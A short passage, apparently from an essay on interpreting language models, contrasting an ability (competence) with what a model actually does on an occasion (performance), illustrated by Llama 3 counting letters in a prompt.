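These standards apply to a particular state of the model, while prompting and fine-tuning mainly test an ability. Someone who can count coins doesn't know how many are in a jar until they count them. Linguists make a related distinction between what a speaker is able to do (competence) and what the speaker does on a given occasion (performance). Millière argues that careful causal experiments can help researchers study competence in language models too.

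The added line in the prompt works, which is good evidence that Llama 3 has some ability to count, but not that it has already counted the 43 m's when it answers 40 without that line.
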